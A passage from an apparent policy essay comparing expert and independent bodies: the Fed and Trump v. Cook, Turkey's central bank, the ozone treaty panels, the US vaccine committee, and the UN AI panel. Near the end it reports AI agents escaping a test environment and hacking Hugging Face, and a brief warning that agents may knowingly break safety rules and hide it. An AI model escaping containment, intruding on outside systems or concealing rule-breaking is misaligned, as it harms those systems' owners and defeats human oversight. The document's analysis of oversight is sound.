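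The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument. Under *Slaughter*, an agency exercises executive power if it enforces a law against private parties, and the Fed does that whenever it fines a bank. Kavanaugh's concurring opinion gives a more practical reason for the exception. He wrote that leaving the Fed's status open might make people wonder whether the president could dismiss several governors at once, and that this uncertainty could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. When the Court exempted the Fed in an earlier order about dismissals, Fortune likewise said the Court was probably trying to prevent a fall in the markets. After the rulings, Slaughter herself complained that Wall Street gets special treatment while agencies that look after ordinary Americans do not.

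In a footnote on the exception, Roberts upheld the Fed's existing powers but declined to say that Congress could add regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Giving the Fed such powers may therefore put its independence at legal risk, which is relevant to the complaint about growing mandates.

The Court did not fully define "cause". The government had argued that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count, and that courts could not review the president's judgement. Cook wanted to limit the word to a few grounds found in other laws, such as neglect of duty, which would have excluded anything she did before taking office. Roberts rejected both positions and required a "substantial threshold". A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Above all, it should ask whether the conduct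 makes the person unfit for office or merely gives the president an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. Without such a limit, governors would know that they could be removed for any past misstep, and would vote with that in mind.

Cook won on the narrower ground that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post had given her none of these. An exchange of documents may be enough to satisfy the hearing requirement. Roberts did not decide whether the mortgage allegation is true or would justify dismissal, and he said the president could try again. Congress could respond by listing the permitted causes, setting out a procedure or abolishing the protection, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out.

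### From the rulings to December 2026

Trump said the ruling was only procedural and promised to act immediately, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). In August his deputy chief of staff, Daniel Scavino, gave Cook three weeks to answer the allegations, according to Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed’s Cook* (2026). Scavino argued that even if her conduct was not a felony, it appeared to show gross negligence in financial transactions. Trump had used much the same wording a year earlier. It connects the mortgages to a financial regulator's duties, as Roberts had asked. Cook replied that there was still no legal basis for removing her, AP (2026) reported. The White House planned to hold a hearing in December.

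By then Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor and Trump's choice, had replaced Powell as chair. The Senate confirmed Warsh on 13 May and he took office on 22 May, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. Powell unusually stayed on the board as a governor, and said he hoped the government would go back to letting the Fed do its work.

Warsh did not deliver lower rates, and in September the Fed raised them for the first time since 2023. Trump said he did not blame Warsh for the increase but thought Warsh should have voted against it. Officials held rates steady in October, though Cook and one other official wanted another increase. Investors expected rates to rise at the meeting on 8–9 December.

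Trump and Warsh have spoken several times. On 3 December Trump announced that Warsh had called that morning to praise the economy. *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Warsh's published calendars omitted their earlier calls, which became known only because Trump mentioned them. Powell had disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. A phone call doesn't show that Warsh gave in to pressure, and he has presided over a rate rise. But Thomas Drechsel could estimate the effect of Nixon's pressure only because presidents' schedules recorded whom they met. If neither side records its contacts, outsiders can't tell whether a conversation was ordinary or part of a pressure campaign.

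### What each safeguard prevented

The law kept Cook in office. Without the court order, she would have been out since August 2025, and Trump could have nominated a successor while Republicans controlled the Senate. But the law did not prevent the investigation of Powell or the second attempt to remove Cook. Cook also won her court case by a single vote, even though the government conceded that a president may not fire governors over policy.

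The Senate confirms governors to the Fed's board but has no control over who leaves. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, blocked Fed nominees for a time because of the Powell investigation, but the blockade had ended by the time Warsh was confirmed. The Democrats won the Senate in November's midterm elections, so from January 2027 they can reject anyone Trump nominates to the board for the rest of his term, as Nick Timiraos explains in an article carried by the Hindustan Times. Trump has named three of the seven governors, and the next scheduled vacancy is Powell's seat in January 2028.

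Powell's decision to stay matters more than one vote usually would, because vacancies could still give Trump's appointees a majority. If Cook lost her case and the Senate refused to confirm a replacement, they would hold three of the six filled seats. If Powell then left too, they would hold three of five without any new confirmation. They could then loosen bank regulation, which the board alone controls, and influence who leads the regional banks.

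Other Federal Reserve officials did the most to keep interest rates from falling. Trump has appointed only three of the 12 officials who vote on rates. Stephen Miran, a White House adviser whom he put on the board in 2025, dissented in favour of lower rates at all six meetings he attended, and another official joined him only once. Warsh can set the board's agenda, direct its senior staff and hold fewer meetings, but he can't set rates without persuading people he did not choose. High inflation also made it easier for officials to resist pressure for lower rates. They would find it harder to refuse a president during a recession, when respectable economists might agree with him.

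The role of markets is the hardest to measure. In April 2025 US shares and the dollar fell sharply after Trump attacked Powell and an adviser said the administration was studying whether it could remove him. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell, but four months later he tried to fire Cook. Fear of market turmoil probably made him more cautious about the chair than about a less well-known governor, and Kavanaugh's opinion suggests that the same fear influenced at least one justice.

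### Turkey

Turkey shows what a president can do without these obstacles. By law, its central bank chooses its own monetary policy. But when Turkey adopted an executive presidency in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint the bank's governor by decree, and from 2019 he also used decrees to dismiss governors. Erdoğan holds that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe.

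| Governor | Left office | Time in office | Annual inflation that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019, dismissed | 39 months | 16.7% |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020, dismissed | 16 months | 14.0% |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021, dismissed | 4 months | 16.2% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | June 2023, replaced | 27 months | 38.2% |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | February 2024, resigned | 8 months | 67.1% |

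Çetinkaya had resisted Erdoğan's demands for lower rates. Ağbal lost his job two days after raising the main rate from 17% to 19%, and his successor, Kavcıoğlu, cut it to 14% by the end of 2021 while inflation was rising. The lira lost 44% of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation reached 85.5% in October 2022, and a group of independent Turkish economists put it at more than twice that. The rate cuts do not explain the whole increase, because energy prices were rising everywhere and Turkey imports most of its fuel, but US inflation peaked at about 9% that year.

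Markets reacted badly to Turkey's policy almost at once, but Erdoğan kept it for nearly two more years. He let a new governor, Erkan, raise rates only after he won re-election in May 2023. The main rate rose from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Official inflation peaked at 75% in May 2024 and was still about 31% at the end of 2025, nearly twice what it had been when Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya.

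## Expert advice that becomes binding: the ozone panels and the US vaccine committee

Unlike central banks, which make decisions themselves, the expert panels on the ozone layer and the US vaccine committee only give advice. A treaty and several American laws turn much of that advice into obligations. Governments still have to agree before new ozone limits take effect. For vaccines, Congress tied insurance coverage and government purchases to the committee's votes, and let one politician choose its members.

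### How the ozone treaty uses experts

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and requires governments to review its limits at least every four years using assessments by expert panels.

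One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. A third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies whether substitutes exist and what they cost. It has about 20 members and five technical committees on uses such as refrigeration and fire suppression, according to *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Governments nominate the members, and the treaty's parties appoint them at their annual meeting, for up to four years at a time.

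The panel's *Terms of reference*, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, forbid members to take instructions from governments or companies. The panel can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, but the rules give no single government that power. The panel does not recommend policy. Governments approve the wording of IPCC summaries, but they do not approve the panel's wording. The panel sends governments its committees' reports unchanged, apart from agreed corrections.

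Governments then decide what to do, and the treaty lets them act unusually quickly. A change to a treaty normally binds only the countries that ratify it. *Article 2* of the Montreal Protocol (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1987) lets the parties use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the adjustment binds every party six months after official notice. For example, most of the adjustments governments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 were due to take effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

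Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. In October 2016, governments agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a family of CFC substitutes that warm the climate. The amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

Governments try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but they can vote as a last resort. In 1987, passing one required the support of two-thirds of the parties present, accounting for at least half of total consumption. The parties later replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developed and developing countries. A government that objects to a tighter limit has a reason to bargain because the others could outvote it. The IPCC has no comparable rule, so a few governments have been able to hold up its timetable.

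### CFCs, from a half cut to a ban

The limits on CFCs show how quickly assessments can lead to rules. The table compares the consumption that governments allowed in developed countries with 1986 levels.

| Decision | Limits on consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

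The panels first reported in 1989. The scientists found that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. The technology experts thought industry could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000. Governments met in London the next year, agreed to that deadline and planned another review for 1992. In 1991 the scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors. Governments then met in Copenhagen and brought the ban forward by four years. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the new limits bound all parties, and they took effect in September 1993.

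Developing countries had longer to phase out CFCs. In its amended form, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) let producers elsewhere keep making some CFCs for them until 2010. It also allowed exemptions for essential uses, which in practice were mainly asthma inhalers.

The panels were only part of the reason for this speed. In March 1988, more than a year before the first technology report, the largest producer, DuPont, announced that it would stop making CFCs. But other companies still had to find out whether they could manage without CFCs, and the panel helped them.

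### Engineers from the industry

Many members of the technology committees worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a detailed history of the treaty, Edward Parson gives these committees much of the credit for its rapid tightening. Engineers who ran factories knew which substitutes worked. They also had to defend their claims to engineers from other companies, so it was hard to exaggerate the difficulty of a change.

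Halons, which firefighters used to put out fires around electronics and aircraft engines, are a good example. Fire-protection specialists on the halon committee found that much of the gas escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Users could prevent most of these losses without a new chemical. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, two years before CFCs, although experts had expected halons to be harder to replace.

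An engineer on a panel might protect an employer's product or promote its substitute, so members must declare their interests every year, including patents, shares, jobs and whoever pays for their work on the panel. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. Members may withhold commercially confidential interests, but must then stay out of all discussion of related topics.

Members' interests caused more trouble over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 governments adjusted the treaty to ban it in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that they would agree on later. The methyl bromide committee had to judge, crop by crop, whether growers could do without it. Its judgements would affect how much particular companies could sell, whereas earlier assessments had mostly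 concerned whole industries.

In February 2003 the United States asked to use about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide. Governments could not agree on the exemptions that November and had to hold a special meeting in March 2004. According to Randolph (2006), a federal appeals judge writing in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the United States got 8,942 tonnes. It could produce or import 7,659 of those and had to take the rest from existing stocks. Pesticide Action Network's *Methyl Bromide in Montreal* claimed this was a defeat for American demands.

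The special meeting also ordered a review of the committee, including its conflict-of-interest forms. *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee*, a 2004 note by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, describes a committee of 39 people. Some worked for fumigation businesses, and 11 had served for ten years or more. Six had resigned in the past year, though the note does not connect this with the dispute. Members from developed countries relied on their governments, organisations or companies to pay for their attendance. Members already had to leave the discussion of any country's request that they had helped prepare or had a financial stake in, but the committee's own co-chairs kept the conflict-of-interest forms.

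The UNEP Ozone Secretariat now publishes these declarations. In his *Disclosure of Interest Declaration*, published in 2026, the co-chair Ian Porter states that he has led research into alternatives to methyl bromide. This expertise is relevant, but a grower seeking an exemption might think it gives Porter a reason to underestimate how hard it is to switch.

The methyl bromide dispute also showed a limit to the treaty's legal force. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US government for allowing new production before existing stocks were used up. Those stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole exemption. Judge Randolph ruled that American courts could not enforce the conditions governments had attached to the exemption. He reasoned that if those conditions were enforceable law, Congress might have unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an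 international body. Adjustments have a stronger legal claim, because Congress included them in its definition of the treaty. Even so, in October 1998 Congress barred the government from phasing out methyl bromide any faster than the treaty required.

American use fell anyway. The US request for 2010 was 15.7% of the 1991 level, according to the government notice *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The last American exemption was for 2016.

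### The unreported CFC-11

Governments report their own production to the secretariat. By 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They had measured the gas at remote stations and found that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings could not easily account for this increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

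The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

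Nobody could have found these emissions by reading official reports, but scientists could detect them because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, has no natural source and lasts for decades. Even so, detection took about five years, and there were too few monitoring stations to locate all of the emissions.

### Why it was easier for ozone

The Montreal Protocol, often held up as a model for other treaties, dealt with an easier problem than most. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Those companies could also make many of the substitutes, so a ban on CFCs gave them a new market. Anyone with the right instruments could check whether the policy was working. In 2022, the scientific panel expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

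Governments argued for years over exemptions for methyl bromide, even though the treaty and its panels were the same as for other chemicals. Thousands of farmers used it on many crops and in different soils, and no single substitute worked for all of them. This suggests that the structure of the industry mattered at least as much as the design of the panels. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch, and the treaty restricted trade in controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so the panels were not the only reason for the treaty's nearly universal membership.

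### How vaccine advice acquired legal force

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, since 1964. For about 30 years its recommendations mattered mainly because doctors respected them. A 1993 law created a programme that buys vaccines for poor and uninsured children, among others, and made the committee responsible for deciding which vaccines to include. The programme now serves about half of American children.

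The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines the committee recommends, at no charge to the patient, once the CDC's director adopts the recommendation. In 2022 Congress extended free coverage to more adults in public insurance programmes. Some states also let pharmacists give only the vaccines the committee recommends.

As with the ozone adjustments, this let the rules keep up with science without a new law each time. But Congress did little to protect the committee's members, whose votes had become so important. The health secretary appoints them, traditionally from candidates screened by CDC staff. They serve overlapping four-year terms, and a law on advisory committees requires a fair balance of views. Members can be removed without cause.

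Congress might not be able to add such protection now. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the powers of another panel, whose advice on screening and other preventive care also binds insurers. The Court did so largely because the health secretary can dismiss that panel's members at will and block their recommendations.

### The dismissals of June 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he announced, without a committee vote, that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. His department pointed out that the Trump administration would otherwise have been unable to appoint a majority of its members until 2028. Staggered terms can slow a new government's takeover of a committee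 only if the government cannot dismiss the existing members.

Kennedy said he dismissed the members because of their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which is published by Children's Health Defense, a group he used to lead. Such ties had become rare by then. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that 43% of members had declared a conflict of interest in 2000 and 5% in 2024.

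Kennedy appointed new members, several of whom had criticised COVID-19 vaccines or vaccine policy. In September 2025 they voted to make COVID-19 vaccination a matter of individual choice. In December they ended the recommendation that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine. On 5 January 2026, without first asking the committee to vote, the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children.

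The CDC's director could have refused to adopt the committee's recommendations, but the director's job was no more secure than the committee members'. Susan Monarez, whom the Senate confirmed as director in July 2025, lost her job within a month. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new members' recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied this.

These changes affected advice more than insurance. Insurers still have to cover a vaccine that the committee leaves to individual choice. But doctors and parents no longer had a clear federal recommendation to follow, and the new members could have withdrawn recommendations altogether.

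### The committee in court

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, suspended the new committee's votes, and blocked the January schedule. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that Murphy found the new membership unbalanced and called some appointees "distinctly unqualified". He did not reinstate the dismissed members, so the committee no longer had enough members to vote.

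The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that Kennedy could not restart the committee because opponents would immediately challenge any new members in court. The chief appeals judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block appointees. The appeal was still pending in November. Fourteen states had brought a separate case in February, and New York joined it shortly before the hearing, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*.

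Critics of Murphy's order, such as Malone and Malone in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, reasonably point out that the Biden administration replaced all the members of two scientific panels at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected the claims of advisers the administration had removed. (Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine committee.) Replacing advisers is therefore not unlawful in itself, and Murphy's findings concerned whom Kennedy chose. But it is uncomfortable for a judge to decide who is qualified to assess vaccines.

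Kennedy's supporters also wonder why the government has done so little to revive the committee. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who opposes vaccine mandates, notes in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the government did not ask the courts to suspend Murphy's order during the appeal, and that Kennedy could have named a new panel at any time. The CDC invited nominations only on 30 October. Jaxen writes in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the committee had not met since December 2025 and that its next meeting was due on 24–26 February 2027.

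The shutdown affects patients because only a working committee can give new vaccines automatic coverage. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers the vaccine because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law. Private insurers do not have to cover it, so some people between 50 and 64 have paid for it themselves.

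### Why appointments became worth controlling

The United States disliked the ozone treaty's limits on methyl bromide, but it could not replace the methyl bromide committee. It had to persuade more than 180 other governments to grant exemptions, and it got part of what it wanted. Kennedy, by contrast, could replace the whole vaccine committee in a day. That power gave him influence over which vaccines insurers paid for, the government bought and pharmacists could offer.

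Governments have more reason to control an expert body when its advice has legal force, but they can have other reasons too. Presidents have replaced environmental advisers whose recommendations have much less direct legal effect, and Kennedy might have wanted a different vaccine committee even if it had only given advice. The ozone panels are safer because many governments share control over appointments and because a separate political decision comes between the advice and the rule. Governments that dislike the advice can fight over that decision instead of the panels' membership. The drawback is that no single government can act on the advice by itself.

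### Rival schedules

Medical societies that used to follow the committee could still depart from its advice, whoever controlled it. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children aged six months to two years, contrary to the CDC's advice. In January 2026 it published a full childhood schedule that kept the vaccines the CDC had downgraded. Other medical societies issued their own advice on vaccines for adults and pregnant women.

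States also began to seek vaccine advice elsewhere. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states did much the same. California changed its insurance and pharmacy laws so they no longer depended on new federal recommendations. Health insurers promised to keep covering established vaccines until the end of 2027, although the promise is voluntary.

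The medical societies could step in quickly because they already had experts, members and a reputation. But The Defender points out that the American Academy of Pediatrics receives money from several vaccine manufacturers, the same kind of tie that Kennedy cited against the dismissed members. The rival schedules also do not always agree, so a family that moves to another state may get different advice.

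President Trump also bypassed the committee. On 10 August 2026 he gave a task force of health officials 90 days to propose changes to childhood vaccination. The task force missed its 8 November deadline, according to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*. Four days after the deadline, the CDC's director indicated that she still wanted the committee to consider the task force's report.

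Much of the committee's audience now follows its substitutes, but they have little legal power. A medical society cannot add a vaccine to the federal programme for children. Money Talks News reports that by December 2025 eight states required insurers to cover vaccines beyond the federal minimum. But state insurance laws do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and those employers cover about two-thirds of Americans who get insurance through a job.

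## The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report

Two international groups of experts now publish regular assessments of AI. Their findings have no legal effect, unlike the votes of the American vaccine committee. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the benefits and harms of civilian AI. The International AI Safety Report, which originated at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, covers the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

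Governments helped choose some of the experts in both groups but have no say over the wording, unlike at the IPCC, where they approve text line by line. The table compares the UN panel's arrangements, as described in its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), with those behind the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| | UN panel | Safety Report |
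|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Mandate from leaders at the 2023 summit |
| Government role in choosing people | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members | Governments nominate advisers, who do not write the text |
| Money and staff | Three governments and a private fund; UN staff | Staff from a British government institute and a Quebec research institute |
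| Final say over the text | The 40 members | The chair and the writing team |
| Disagreement | Members need only agree broadly | Writers decide which objections to accept |
| Timetable | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects | Yearly, with shorter updates |

### How the United Nations chose its panel

The General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI policy with the panel's findings available to them. The resolution directs the panel to assess existing research but gives it no power to make a company open its models or records.

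The draft that governments were negotiating in March 2025 included a committee of 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). Governments eventually settled on a single panel of 40.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026.

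The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American and Ukrainian reasons. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not reject him alone.

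Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. At the IPCC, a few governments can delay a timetable for years, but the General Assembly decides by majority, so it could outvote the United States.

The members come from 37 countries. The United States has two members, although its government opposed the panel, and China and Germany also have two each. Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

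Members can keep that promise not to take instructions and still hesitate to criticise their employers. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, discusses this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

### Writing the preliminary report

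The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. Members held more than 60 online meetings and spent three days together in Madrid. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Bengio explaining how they organised the work.

The panel chose seven themes and set up a working group for each, covering subjects such as the science of AI, its economic effects, and child safety. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and they could read the drafts and attend the meetings of all the others. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. In Madrid the members added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, to make urgent decisions about the text.

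The panel found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also warned that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions. It added that governments may not have clear evidence of a danger until it is too late to act on it.

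The panel had full discretion over the content. Three United Nations University staff members helped with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administrative matters.

The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but it presented the report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had deliberately been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She had told the General Assembly in June that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

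As with the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise, readers of a consensus report learn what nearly everyone accepts, but not what the most worried members believe or why others disagree. Ressa's description assumes that most of the findings the panel left out were alarming. Some members may have thought the agreed text too gloomy, and a consensus report does not show how many.

### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

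Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI did not detect the breach for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

On 21 September, ten weeks later, the panel published a brief on the attack as world leaders gathered in New York. By comparison, the IPCC allowed six weeks just for nominating authors for its 2021 volume on physical science. The European Union had asked the panel in June how it would respond to developments between annual reports, so the brief met an existing demand.

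*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's members thought the immediate lesson of the attack was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity. But they were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

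The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". At the UN, this label usually means that staff have not finished editing a document for official publication, so readers can infer little from it about the quality of the science. Whether scientists outside the panel checked the brief matters more. Oweke wrote before the attack that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. In June, Bengio still described a system for consulting outside experts as something the panel might set up.

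According to the announcement of the brief, the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. This protects the panel from political editing but does not replace scientific review. The announcement describes no outside review, whereas the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

The panel also had to work with limited evidence. OpenAI engaged two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. But METR's review would be brief and answer specific questions, without looking for every cause of the incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Investigators can establish from server records that an agent entered a system, but to show that it knowingly broke a rule, they need its instructions, training and recorded reasoning, most of which only the developer can supply.

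The announcement claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which goes well beyond a single attack. The panel had more than one case to go on, because it compared the incident with wider research on agents that pursue the wrong goals. Even so, an IPCC summary would normally have to give a confidence level for such a claim, and governments would want to know what "unravelling" meant. With a similar confidence scale, the panel could publish quickly without making tentative conclusions sound settled.

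A later brief covered a very different subject. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary posted on 20 November by a network of UN innovation staff, describes the panel's finding that a country can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. The panel also found that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. China had urged the panel in February to make capacity-building a "core issue", and many developing countries have similar priorities. The panel therefore seems to be choosing subjects that matter to different groups of governments. That makes its work more relevant, though an outsider cannot tell how much the choice owed to diplomacy rather than science.

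### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) argued that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not say how much each gave, whether the contributions were money or services, or what conditions applied. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and his co-authors wanted outsiders to have enough information to check whether any donor or company had captured the panel, though they did not claim that any had. Tech Policy Press, which published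 their criticism, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relies heavily on results from AI developers or groups close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the tasks that agents can complete are getting longer. The panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

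The panel can't avoid this evidence entirely, because developers often have the only access to a model before its release. "Close to developers" also covers groups in different positions, such as a company's own staff and a nonprofit that depends on the company for access. But the panel could easily state, for each important result, who ran the test, who paid for it and whether anyone else had repeated it. This would help a minister more than a general warning about self-assessment.

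The critics also wondered why frontier models and catastrophic risks got more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio, for example, is affiliated with LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Such an interest may not be financial, so a financial declaration might not reveal it.

Bengio had already told governments in June that the panel as a whole had chosen the seven themes, most of which concern AI's effects on society rather than the behaviour of frontier models. His account did not cover how the panel decided which findings to put first.

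Another critic, McNeil (2026), thought the panel was too favourable to AI. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* argues that the panel warns about a few companies' power while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on those companies' investment. McNeil also doubts that a "strictly scientific" mandate can keep politics out, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves a political judgement. The two criticisms are compatible, since experts can give catastrophic risks too much space in a report and still assume that every country should adopt AI quickly.

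The final complaint is that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own, coordinates the secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments were unwilling to give the office this job during the negotiations. UN agencies compete for donors and mandates, so governments wanted to draw on a wider group of them and limit their work to administration and logistics. The secretariat does include staff from other agencies, but the office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates it.

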